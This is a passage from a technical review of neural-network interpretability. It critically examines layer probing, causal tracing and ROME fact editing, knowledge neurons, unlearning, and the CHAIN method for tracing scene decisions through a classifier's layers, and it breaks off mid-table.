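Harder tasks came later when their position was measured by accuracy, as the pipeline view predicts. But when it was measured by gain, every task peaked near the start, and unusual parts of speech came before usual ones. The first three layers supplied about three-quarters of the total gain on both part-of-speech tasks. The order also varied between the seven models, so Kunz and Kuhlmann questioned how general such findings are.

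The label "unusual parts of speech sit in layer 6" fails here partly because it marks the point where contributions from several layers have accumulated and leaves out the layers that made most of them. But a large early gain may also come from easy cases, so these results don't show that later layers add nothing to the difficult ones.

### Locations that change with the method and the model

In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) extended the question from grammar to the meanings of words. They studied 58 features of words, such as how frequent, concrete or pleasant they are, mostly based on people's ratings or reactions. They tested ten models with up to 64 layers, five of BERT's general type and five that generate text. At each layer, they used a linear model to predict the features from the word's vector, then subtracted its score on randomly shuffled values to correct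 for chance.

A word's vector depends on the text around it, so they obtained the vectors in three ways:

- They gave the model the word by itself.
- They put the word into a fixed question about its meaning.
- They took the average over 50 sentences that contained the word.

Switching between these methods moved the apparent location of a feature about as much as switching models did. Scores peaked later and more sharply for words on their own. For words in context, scores stayed at 80 to 90 percent of their maximum through much of the network, so naming a best layer would exaggerate a small difference. The final layer was not the best for any feature in any model.

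The features still followed a rough order. Frequency and similar properties peaked in earlier layers than emotional and sensory ones. When the researchers averaged over 50 sentences and ranked the features by depth, the rankings of any two models had a correlation above 0.30, and some models of the same type had correlations above 0.70. A correlation of 0.30 is weak, but the agreement is hard to explain as an accident of one model. The evidence therefore supports the relative order of features better than any particular layer number.

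Results on programming languages are similar. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, looked for neurons that respond to constructs such as a loop, but not to the same keyword in a comment or a string. The ranking of constructs by their share of such neurons was broadly similar in two code-writing models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the signal was clearest around layers 17 to 19 in one model and layers 6 to 7 in the other. Two models are too few to show what caused the difference, but the result is a good reason to check a layer label before applying it to another model.

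### Information that a probe can read but the model may not use

Even a stable location would not show that the model uses the information there. The experiment Belinkov recounts comes from *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), which he wrote with Ravichander and Hovy. Probes detected the tense of a sentence and whether its subject and object were singular or plural, even when these properties could not have helped the model with its task. Probes did about equally well whether or not the task required the property, even when the researchers trained the word vectors from scratch so that the models could not inherit the information from ready-made ones.

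In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and three colleagues took the opposite approach and removed information to see whether the model used it. To test parts of speech, for example, they erased part-of-speech information from the representation that BERT passes to its word-prediction step, then measured how the predictions changed.

The erasure takes several rounds. A linear classifier first finds a direction $w$ that separates, say, nouns from verbs. If $w$ has length 1, the part of a vector $h$ along that direction can be subtracted:

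$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

Suppose nouns have the vector (4, 1) and verbs have (−4, 2). The first number separates them most clearly, so the first round of removal sets it to zero and leaves (0, 1) and (0, 2). A new classifier can still tell these apart by the second number, so a second round sets that to zero too. In a real model with hundreds of dimensions, much other information remains.

Elazar and colleagues found that high probe accuracy for a property did not mean that BERT used the property to predict words. This undermines a common reading of the pipeline, because probes can identify parts of speech well at some layer even if BERT doesn't rely on them there and later layers don't build grammar out of them. But the mistake of inferring use from probe accuracy is not specific to depth, since a network with one hidden layer could also contain information that its output ignores.

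Erasure is also limited because it removes only what a linear classifier can find, so a later layer might recover the property through nonlinear computation. It can also destroy other information that shares the same directions. An erasure in an early layer may have little effect because later layers compensate, as they did for missing attention heads.

### Phrases before clauses

The pipeline compares separate tasks, but composition within grammar would mean that BERT assembles phrases into a sentence. Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational Probing*, tested for such an order by combining the expected layer with a probe for grammatical trees. In "The concert caused a major stir", "major" depends on "stir", which depends on "caused", so "major" and "caused" are two steps apart. The probe learns a matrix $B$ that makes distances between word vectors match these numbers of steps:

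$$d(h_i, h_j) = \lVert B h_i - B h_j \rVert$$

Linking the nearest words then gives a tree. Someya and colleagues separated the links inside phrases, such as "a major stir", from the links between the main verb and its direct dependents. In both sizes of BERT, the links inside phrases became readable in earlier layers than the links to the main verb. In GPT-2, both kinds emerged at about the same depth, so a model can evidently arrive at a readable sentence structure without building phrases first.

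Someya and colleagues also related the timing to mistakes in grammar. BERT had to prefer "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" to the same sentence with "avoids". The overall structure tended to appear too early when the smaller version failed and too late when the larger version failed. They suggest that there is an optimal time to combine the parts. If so, the order across layers matters for the answer, and a label for the finished structure would leave that order out. But the evidence is thin, because the two versions made only 16 and 17 mistakes in 1,000 pairs of sentences. Whatever caused the mistakes could also have caused the difference in timing.

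### Are "oval" and "horizontal" the parts of "dax"?

To test composition, it helps to know in advance which concepts make up which others, so Lovering and Pavlick (2022) used artificial images in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*. The shapes in each image have one of three forms (rectangle, oval or polygon), one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring) and one of two edges (clean or fuzzy). The 18 combinations have invented names. A "dax", for instance, consists of ovals with clean edges in a horizontal layout, and a "blick" differs only in shape.

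Lovering and Pavlick examined five image networks. Three had already learned from large image collections, and two learned only from the new images. Four tests, inspired by the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory of concepts, asked whether the networks treat a dax as something made of parts:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Do the predicted names follow the visible features? | Yes, with about 98% accuracy |
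| Can a probe recognise a part, such as "vertical", in combinations it has not seen? | Mostly, with about 75% accuracy after learning from one class per part, and more after learning from many |
| Does removing one part leave the others readable? | Largely yes |
| Does removing a part stop the network from using it to choose a name? | No, in all five networks |

The last result resembles the one from amnesic probing, and Lovering and Pavlick used the same removal method. After they erased the layout from a network's final representation, the classifier that chose the names still distinguished the layouts far better than chance. Further rounds of erasure damaged every concept, including those they wanted to keep. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the network might represent "oval", "horizontal" and the combination "oval and horizontal" separately, and use only the combination to choose the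 name. The removal method could also be the cause, since it handles only linear information.

Even if the combination has its own representation in the final layer, the network might have built it from the parts in earlier layers. Lovering and Pavlick predicted that, if so, the parts should become readable before the whole, and mistakes about the whole should come from mistakes about the parts.

To check the predictions, they trained probes for shape, layout and edge at every layer and a separate classifier for the name. They then calculated how often the three probes together would give the right name. If the probes are right 90, 80 and 95 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three are right on 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 68 percent, of images. A name classifier that uses the same parts should be about as accurate.

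Both predictions held on average. The names became readable only after the parts, and in most networks the direct classifier was about as accurate as the combined probes, and often slightly better.

But the first prediction could hardly have failed. Anyone who can tell that an image shows a dax can also tell that it shows ovals, and mistaking a dax for another class of ovals still gets the shape right. The parts should therefore be at least as easy to decode as the whole, however the network arrives at the name. The only likely exception is a part that a linear probe can't detect even though the classifier can name the classes. This objection doesn't apply to the phrases in BERT, because knowing the links around the main verb does not reveal the links inside each phrase.

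Comparing individual images was a stricter test. If the classifier builds names from the same parts the probes detect, it should call a dax a "blick" when a probe mistakes the dax's ovals for rectangles. Lovering and Pavlick measured how well the combined probes predicted the classifier's answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. In most networks the value was low until the final layer, which means the probes and the classifier made mistakes on different images, even though they made similar numbers of them. One network trained on captioned images may be an exception.

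Lovering and Pavlick call this result inconclusive. If a layer does not yet distinguish ovals from rectangles, the probe and the classifier both perform at chance. Their predictions, if independent, would agree only half the time, even if both depend on the same imprecise information about shape. Low agreement would be stronger evidence against composition in layers where the probes already identify the parts accurately.

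### What an order of readability can show

The two imaginary bicycle networks had the same unit labels but combined their units differently. Layer labels also don't show how a network combines features. Even if probes can decode "oval" and "horizontal" at layer 3 and "dax" at layer 6, the network may recognise a dax from other features of the image.

The order in which concepts become readable across layers is therefore compatible with composition but does not establish it. That order can count against a specific proposal, as when phrases and clauses emerge together in GPT-2, and it can suggest where to look for a connection. Testing whether a network builds "dax" from "oval" would require removing "oval" at layer 3 and checking whether "dax" disappears at layer 6. Lovering and Pavlick removed concepts only from the networks' final representations and left the inner layers for future work.

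## Facts located in a layer: causal tracing and the test of editing

Probes only read information from a layer. Causal tracing changes activations inside a language model and measures how the answer changes, so it can test whether the model uses that information. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to place the recall of facts in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters. They then successfully rewrote individual facts by editing those layers. Later experiments showed that edits also work in layers where tracing does not place the fact, so a successful edit is weaker evidence of a fact's location than it first seemed.

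### Tracing one fact

Causal tracing compares three runs of the model on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which building the sentence is about, so "Seattle" becomes unlikely.
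3. In the restoration run, they add the noise again but replace the vector for one token at one layer with its saved value. The layers after it then run as usual.

If one restored vector brings "Seattle" back, it must carry information about the subject that the later layers can use. The *indirect effect* of the vector is the recovery in the probability of the right answer $o$:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

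*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) shows a trace in which the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring a vector in the corrupted run raised the probability to 0.462, the indirect effect would be 0.461, half of what the noise had removed.

Across 1,000 facts, Meng and colleagues found that the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector recovered up to 8.7 points, with the peak at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name. Restoring vectors in the last layers at the end of the sentence also had strong effects, as expected, because the model produces its answer there.

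They then restored the outputs of the MLP layers and the attention layers separately. At the end of the subject's name, restoring MLP outputs had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. In another test, they restored an early vector but kept the later MLP outputs for that token at their corrupted values. Vectors in the lowest layers then lost their effect, so these vectors evidently help only because the middle MLP layers process them further.

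Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers take in a subject and output properties the model has memorised. In their account, these outputs add up, and attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well, so they did not claim that layer 15 was special. Tracing could hardly have singled out one layer, since researchers usually restore several neighbouring MLP layers at once, often ten, to get a clear effect.

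### Rewriting a fact in one layer

To test their hypothesis, Meng and colleagues developed an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP layer as a memory. An input vector $k$, the key, stands for a subject, and the output $Wk$ holds its properties. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. Find the key $k_*$ by averaging the layer's activations over short texts that end in "Space Needle".
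2. Search for an output $v_*$ that makes the whole model answer "Paris" but hardly changes how it continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Change the matrix so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$, with as little disturbance to other keys as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

Here $C$ describes which keys occur in ordinary text. The change is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix. In a tiny example where $C$ has no influence, let

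$$W = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \quad k_* = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \quad v_* = \begin{pmatrix}0\\3\end{pmatrix}, \quad \hat W = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

After the edit, the key (1, 0) produces (0, 3) instead of (2, 0), and the unrelated key (0, 1) still produces (0, 1). But the output for the key (1, 1), which partly resembles the edited key, changes from (2, 1) to (0, 4), so an edit can also affect the outputs for similar subjects.

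Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The false answer became more likely than the true one in practically every case, and in 96.4 percent of cases when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects whose facts should not have changed, the true answer remained more likely 75.4 percent of the time, down from 78.1 percent before editing. Edits at layer 18, close to the peak of the traces, carried over best to new wordings. The researchers concluded that they understood both where and how the model stores facts. But they had compared averages over many facts, which don't show whether an individual fact is easiest to edit where its own trace peaks.

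### Knowledge neurons for facts and for grammar

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, had already tried to locate facts in single neurons. They gave a 12-layer version of BERT, with 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They scored each neuron with Integrated Gradients, raising only that neuron's activation from 0 to its usual value, so the score equals the drop in the probability of the right answer from ablating that neuron. They then kept the neurons that scored highly across most wordings of a fact, an average of 4.13 per fact. This number is small partly because they adjusted the cut-off until the average for each relation lay between two and five.

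When Dai and colleagues set a fact's neurons to zero in BERT, the probability of the right answer fell by 29 percent on average. This is weak confirmation, because the score they used to choose the neurons selects those whose zeroing does harm. Their test on sentences from the web is more convincing. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 when a sentence contained both the subject and the answer (hidden from BERT), and 0.019 when it contained only the subject.

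Most of these neurons were in BERT's top layers rather than its middle ones. This may still be compatible with the GPT-2 XL result, because Dai and colleagues examined the position of the blank, whereas the middle layers of GPT-2 XL mattered at the subject's name.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. BERT had to match a noun with either a singular word ("this" or "that") or a plural one ("these" or "those"). One neuron in layer 10 stood out for the singular words and another in layer 9 for the plural ones. Zeroing the plural neuron also made other plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely, so its role extended beyond the four words used to find it.

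However, it also made "scattered" less likely, a word that usually comes before plural nouns but is also correct in "scattered rioting". The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words tend to occur together more than a rule of grammar. Zeroing the neurons reversed BERT's choice in at most 5.2 percent of sentence pairs, so the rest of the network could usually still produce the correct choice.

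Niu and colleagues also tested whether ROME's edits carry over to related prompts, as a change in knowledge should. After they edited GPT-2 XL to make Rome the capital of Canada, it completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After an edit that made the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They concluded that MLP layers store patterns of word use, which shouldn't be called "knowledge".

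The first failure is less serious than it looks, because Meng and colleagues had said that the model stores the two directions of a fact separately and that changing both requires two edits. The failure with "tooth pain" is more serious, because anyone who believed the layer held a fact about dentists would expect the edit to cover a synonym. But it isn't evidence of composition across depth, since a look-up table with one entry per phrase would fail in the same way.

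### Comparing traces and edits fact by fact

Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing a fact shows where to edit it. They used GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that it completed correctly. They traced each fact and applied ROME at nine different layers. If $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer before the edit and $p'$ its probability afterwards, the success of the edit is

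$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p' - p}{1 - p}$$

An edit that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8 thus scores 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, a larger tracing effect at a layer should predict a higher score for edits at that layer. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

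ROME's average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other layer tested except the last, which may have left little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried four other editing problems and three other methods: MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, and retraining restricted to either one layer or five. The table uses their example, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", and gives the largest improvement in prediction from tracing with any of the four methods.

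| Problem | Aim of the edit | Extra variation explained by tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer it gave when the name was noisy | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Make it answer "Spain" although the name is noisy | 3.2 points |

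When facts were amplified by retraining one layer, the choice of layer explained only 38.3 percent of the variation in editing success. Adding the tracing results explained just 1 percentage point more, although most of the variation was still unexplained. Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which uses the same noisy input, but the choice of layer still mattered far more.

The result was the same for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. It also held in GPT-2 XL, with a second set of facts, and when Hase and colleagues located facts by ablation instead of tracing. They caution that they tested only short English sentences and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

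These findings are consistent with the earlier averages, because tracing and editing can both work best in the middle layers on average even if their best layers differ for individual facts. In GPT-J, tracing suggested that many facts were in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, although ROME and MEMIT edit facts successfully in layers 4 to 9.

### How an edit can override a fact

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so a new answer only has to outweigh the old one. Suppose five middle layers each add 1 point to the score for "Seattle", and an edit makes a different layer add 8 points to the score for "Paris". The model now answers "Paris" because it outscores "Seattle" 8 to 5, although the five layers work as before.

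ROME is well suited to overriding what the other layers contribute, because it chooses $v_*$ by the whole model's answer and can settle on any output strong enough to prevail. But overriding isn't the full explanation. Hase and colleagues point out that later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, so it is surprising that new information can enter at so many different depths.

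An edit could also override a stored fact in a network with a single hidden layer, since increasing the weight from almost any active unit to "Paris" could change the answer. The mistaken prediction that a fact is easiest to change where it is stored therefore comes largely from assuming that new information must replace the old. This mistake is only limited evidence that labels mislead because they ignore composition across depth.

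### Whether a successful edit confirms a location

If editing any of many places gives the same result, a successful edit is poor evidence for any one of them. Wang and Veitch (2025) showed this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, which studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. They used probes to find the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a "truthful" direction to the output of these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing this at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect.

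This is weaker evidence that the 16 heads encode truthfulness than it looks, because the directions came from the same activations as the probes. A head on which the probe did badly was also likely to get a poor direction. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Editing random heads then often worked as well as editing the selected ones, and about as well as editing all the heads at once. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these single-head edits matched the edit to all the heads, and the probes had not done well on any of those five heads.

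The experiment concerns a general tendency to answer truthfully, not the recall of one fact. Most of the 24 heads did not match the full edit, so location can still affect how well an edit works. But if five separate heads can each control truthfulness, then controlling it through one head can't show that it is stored there.

This weakens the argument that ROME's success shows facts are stored in the middle layers. For the same reason, the results of Hase and colleagues don't show that the traces were wrong. Hase and colleagues say that tracing and editing test different things. Tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact, and editing shows where an intervention can change the answer. They add that understanding a model's mechanism better may not always help people change its behaviour. Niu and colleagues object to this pessimism. They blame the narrow focus on MLP weights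 and expect an account of the whole circuit to lead to better control.

### Recall in several steps

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced the recall of a fact through more of the network. For a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by", they stopped the last token from attending to particular earlier tokens in a few neighbouring layers, then measured how much the probability of "Apple" fell. They ran the test on about 1,200 facts in each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

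Blocking the last token's attention to the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 percent, most in the middle and upper layers. Blocking its attention to the other words, which express the relation ("is owned by"), lowered the probability by 35 to 45 percent, at earlier layers. The last token therefore seems to receive information about the relation first and about the subject later.

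They also examined what the subject's vector contains by converting it into a ranking of words, as the model does with its final vector. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the words for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Among the top 50 words, the share that also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject rose across the layers to nearly 50 percent. The share was 4.1 percent for the averaged initial vectors of the subject's tokens in GPT-2 XL. Most of the increase came from the early MLP layers.

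Geva and colleagues conclude that recall has three steps:

1. Early MLP layers add many properties to the vector at the end of the subject's name.
2. The relation passes to the last token.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to pick out the right property.

This kind of extraction appeared in about 70 percent of predictions. The heads' own weights often contained links between subjects and properties, so some of the model's information about a subject may be stored outside the MLP layers.

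This account helps to explain what causal tracing had found. These models process text from left to right, so they compute the vector at the end of "Space Needle" before they reach "is in downtown". That vector can contain "Seattle" only as one of several properties of the building, and a later step has to select it. In line with the modest claim that labels are incomplete, the label "recalls facts" for a middle layer may be accurate for one step but leave out how the model combines the subject with the relation.

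The evidence has limits. Geva and colleagues studied only simple sentences that the model completed correctly. Blocking attention also disturbs normal processing, and later layers may compensate for the blocked attention, as they do when researchers ablate attention heads.

### Localisation in recent editing and unlearning research

Where models recall facts also varies between them. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) extends these experiments to newer model families and reports that models based on Qwen concentrate factual associations more in attention than in MLP layers. An editing method that always targets the MLP layers may therefore suit some models better than others.

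Some researchers already edit without tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of edits to moral judgements, applied ROME at a software package's default layer. This is reasonable because in GPT-J, choosing one good layer for all facts worked better than following each fact's trace. Others look for more precise targets. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons to edit and leaves the last layers untouched, because those layers are closely tied to the model's general language ability.

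Location may matter more for *unlearning*, which aims to remove knowledge or abilities from a model. An edit that only outweighs "Seattle" with "Paris" could leave the old association in the weights, where a different prompt or further training might bring it out. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating selected attention heads can remove specific capabilities. This shows that the capabilities depend on those heads, but not that the heads contain everything needed to restore them. *LACUNA* (2026) offers a testbed for measuring how precisely unlearning methods locate what they should remove. Causal tracing has so far been a poor guide to which layer to edit, and it is still unclear whether more precise localisation makes removal more thorough.

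## A scene decision traced through five layers: the CHAIN method

Placing a concept or a fact in one layer doesn't explain how the network gets from that layer to the next. The CHAIN method of Wang and colleagues tries to describe the whole route. For example, to explain why an image classifier labelled a photograph as a pasture, it traces the decision back through objects, parts, materials and colours, each in its own layer. CHAIN addresses the objection that concept labels ignore depth, but much of the order it reports comes from its own assumptions.

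### Splitting a class into concepts from one layer

CHAIN is a response to the two methods that Wang and colleagues criticise: Network Dissection (by Bau and colleagues) and Interpretable Basis Decomposition. It keeps a central idea of Interpretable Basis Decomposition, which is to write a class as a sum of concepts.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, start from the last step of a scene classifier, which multiplies the activations $a$ of the layer before by a weight vector $w_k$ to get the score for class $k$. They train a linear classifier for each of 660 objects and parts, which gives every concept $c$ a direction $q_c$ in that layer's activation space, much like a CAV. They then write the class weights as a sum of a few concept directions:

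$$w_k = s_1 q_{c_1} + \dots + s_n q_{c_n} + r$$

The coefficients $s_i$ have to be positive, because people understand a reason more easily when it is the presence of a sofa than when it is the absence of one. The residual $r$ is whatever the chosen concepts don't cover. Multiplying both sides by $a$ splits the score of a particular image in the same way.

Suppose the weights for "living room" are (3, 2, 1), and the directions for "sofa" and "table" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The coefficients are 3 and 2, and the residual is (0, 0, 1). For an image with activations (2, 1, 4), the sofa contributes 6 to the score, the table 2 and the residual 4. The sofa accounts for half the score, and the residual, which neither concept explains, accounts for a third.

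In a real example, the wall contributed 24.8 percent of a living-room score, the sofa 9.3 percent and the table 6.25 percent, while 40.2 percent remained unexplained. For a topiary garden, the largest named contribution was "hedge" at 21 percent, but the list also included "tail" and "sheep". For ResNet-50, the 660 concepts left an average of 65.9 percent of the score unexplained, which is a poor result, though the method does report it.

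Zhou and colleagues used only objects and parts in their experiments, so the objection that colours belong in earlier layers doesn't apply. But Wang and colleagues are right that a decomposition within one layer is incomplete, because it doesn't show how the network came to represent a sofa.

### Three steps, repeated backwards

CHAIN first finds a direction for each concept in the layer assigned to it. For concept $k$ in layer $l$, it looks for weights $t^{l,k}$ that predict from the activations $a_n^l$ whether example $n$ contains the concept ($z_n = 1$) or not ($z_n = 0$):

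$$\min_{t^{l,k}} \; \frac{1}{2}\sum_n \big(t^{l,k} a_n^l - z_n\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert t^{l,k} \rVert_1$$

The second term penalises the total size of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero. This leaves each concept with a small group of units and so addresses the complaint about Network Dissection.

The next step measures how much the units of an earlier layer matter to a later concept in one image. CHAIN switches off various sets of these units and runs the rest of the network each time. It records the average activation of every earlier unit over the whole image, $x_n$, and the average activation of the later concept, $y_n$. Then it fits a linear model:

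$$\min_{w} \; \frac{1}{2}\sum_n h(e_n)\,\big(w x_n - y_n\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1, \qquad h(e_n) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert e_n - \mathbf{1} \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

The vector $e_n$ has a 1 for each unit left on and a 0 for each unit off, so the squared distance in $h$ is the number of units switched off. If $\sigma^2$ is 10, a run with 5 units off gets a weight of 0.61 and a run with 30 off gets 0.05. The model is therefore local, meaning it mainly describes the network close to its normal state.

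Finally, CHAIN translates the unit weights $w$ into concepts. It collects the earlier layer's concept directions as the columns of a matrix $\Phi$ and looks for a sum of at most $\epsilon$ of them that comes close to $w$:

$$\min_{\alpha} \; \lVert \Phi \alpha - w^T \rVert^2 \quad \text{with at most } \epsilon \text{ nonzero entries in } \alpha$$

Suppose the earlier layer has three units, "torso" has the direction (1, 1, 0), "wheel" has (0, 0, 1), and the weights for "horse" are (2, 1.8, 0.1). The best single concept is "torso" with a coefficient of 1.9, which leaves only 0.1 unexplained in each unit. CHAIN then treats "torso" as the later concept and repeats the procedure one layer further back.

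For the links from parts to materials and from materials to colours, CHAIN keeps only the concept with the largest product $w \cdot t$. Wang and colleagues state that this gives the same answer as the last step with $\epsilon = 1$, but that is guaranteed only if all concept directions are equally long, which the first step does not ensure. For example, with $w = (2, 1)$, a concept with direction (1, 0.5) fits perfectly and has a product of 2.5. A concept with direction (3, 0) fits worse but has a product of 6, so CHAIN would choose it.

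### From a pasture to the colour orange

Wang and colleagues applied CHAIN to ResNet-18, an image classifier that had learned from ImageNet and then from Places365, a collection with 365 kinds of scene. They took their concepts from Broden, the labelled image collection behind Network Dissection, and assigned one level of concept to each of five layers. One of their examples is a photograph that the network correctly classified as a pasture:

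| Layer | Level of concept | Concept in the pasture example |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Scene | Pasture |
| conv5 | Object | Horse, along with grass and a fence |
| conv4 | Part | Torso |
| conv3 | Material | Skin |
| conv2 | Colour | Orange |

Switching off units in conv5 shows which ones the pasture score depends on, and CHAIN translates those units into objects, including a horse. Switching off units in conv4 shows which ones the horse concept depends on, and CHAIN translates them as "torso". The same procedure traces the torso to skin and skin to the color orange.

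These links rest on interventions in the network, so they are better evidence of dependence than an overlap score or a probe. A further test, which Wang and colleagues did not try, would be to make the horse grey in the photograph. If the network recognises this horse by its orange skin, the change should weaken "skin", "torso", "horse" and "pasture" in turn.

Other chains look equally natural. CHAIN traces "hedge" back to "plant", "foliage" and "green", and "swimming pool" to "water". But for one house with a pool, it lists "bush" among the parts behind "house", although a bush is not part of a house. The network may use the garden as evidence for the house, or its directions for bushes and houses may overlap.

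### Houses with a kerb, a hedge or a pool

Wang and colleagues tested whether the explanations vary sensibly by comparing houses by a roadside kerb, houses with a hedge and houses with a swimming pool, using 20 images of each. They measured how far apart the unit weights $w$ were, both for "house" as the scene at the output and for "house" as an object in conv5. The spread of a set is the average distance of its images from the set's mean, and the gap between two sets is the distance between their means.

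| Inference distance | House as a scene | House as an object |
|---|---|---|
| Spread, kerb | 0.066 | 0.214 |
| Spread, hedge | 0.080 | 0.201 |
| Spread, pool | 0.094 | 0.230 |
| Gap, kerb and hedge | 0.072 | 0.113 |
| Gap, kerb and pool | 0.134 | 0.151 |
| Gap, hedge and pool | 0.112 | 0.127 |

The houses with pools stand apart from the others for the scene, but the three sets overlap for the object. Wang and colleagues conclude that the network infers the house in a similar way whatever surrounds it.

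That conclusion is doubtful. All three gaps are larger for the object than for the scene, and they look small only because the spread is larger too. If two sets of 20 images came from the same population, their means would differ by roughly the spread times $\sqrt{2/20}$, or about 0.07 here. The actual gaps are 0.11 to 0.15, so the surroundings probably affect how the network detects the house.

Wang and colleagues also compared different concepts. The weights for the objects "kerb", "hedge" and "swimming pool" formed three separate groups. They measured the weights for the scene "orchard" on 20 orchard images. These were 0.24 to 0.27 away from the weights for "house", roughly twice the largest gap between two sets of houses. But almost any method would find a difference between weights that describe different concepts.

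Wang and colleagues do not compare CHAIN with another method or report how well the linear models fit. They don't remove a concept that CHAIN identifies as important to see whether the decision changes. They mainly argue that the explanations agree with what people see in the pictures, for instance that a pool matters in images with pools.

Such agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness. Zhou and colleagues asked online raters which of two explanations for the same decision was more reasonable. On average, the raters preferred Interpretable Basis Decomposition to Network Dissection and to plain heatmaps, even though its explanations for ResNet-50 did not attribute most of the score to named concepts. Sensible explanations may not help people much either. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict a scene classifier's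 output. People were right 64.8 percent of the time with eight-concept explanations and 60.0 percent with only example images, and both figures varied widely between people.

### An order that the method assumes

CHAIN looks only for colours in conv2, only for materials in conv3 and only for parts in conv4. Every explanation therefore has to run from scene to object, part, material and colour, whatever the network does. If a network recognised horses by the texture of their coats and ignored their shape, CHAIN would still name a part in conv4.

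The assumption has some basis, since Bau and colleagues found that simple concepts become less dominant in later layers. But in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, nearly half the concepts that matched units were still parts, materials or colours. A network with such units could use "green" directly as evidence for a pasture, and CHAIN would miss this. A fair test would include all concepts as candidates in every layer, or assign the levels in the wrong order and check whether the fit gets worse.

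Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" also assumes that the network learns to detect beds first. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how easily a linear model could learn Broden's concepts from the features of a ResNet-18, and compared this with how well a scene classifier had learned its classes. The concepts were often harder to learn. One explanation for "bathroom" used a toilet, a shower, a countertop, a bathtub and a screen door, and all five were harder to learn than "bathroom". Some of these objects may score badly because they are small or have few labelled examples, so the result doesn't rule out that a network uses them. But it undermines the assumption that the concepts in an explanation are always simpler than the scene they explain.

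The concept directions also depend on the pictures used to find them. Ramaswamy and colleagues computed CAVs for 32 concepts in a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, first with one part of Broden and then with another. Both CAVs for a concept usually detected it well, but the cosine similarity between them averaged only about 0.08, which is close to a right angle. They did not test CHAIN, but CHAIN derives its directions from Broden in a similar way. With different photographs, it might therefore have linked the horse to something other than a torso.

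### What a linear link leaves out

Even when a linear model includes the right concepts in the right layers, it can hide how the network combines them. Suppose a later concept depends on two earlier units, each with activation 1 when on. The rule could be that the concept is active if either unit is on, or only if both are. The table shows the best linear fit to each rule, with every combination counted equally and no penalty on the weights.

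| Units on | "Either" rule | Linear fit | "Both" rule | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
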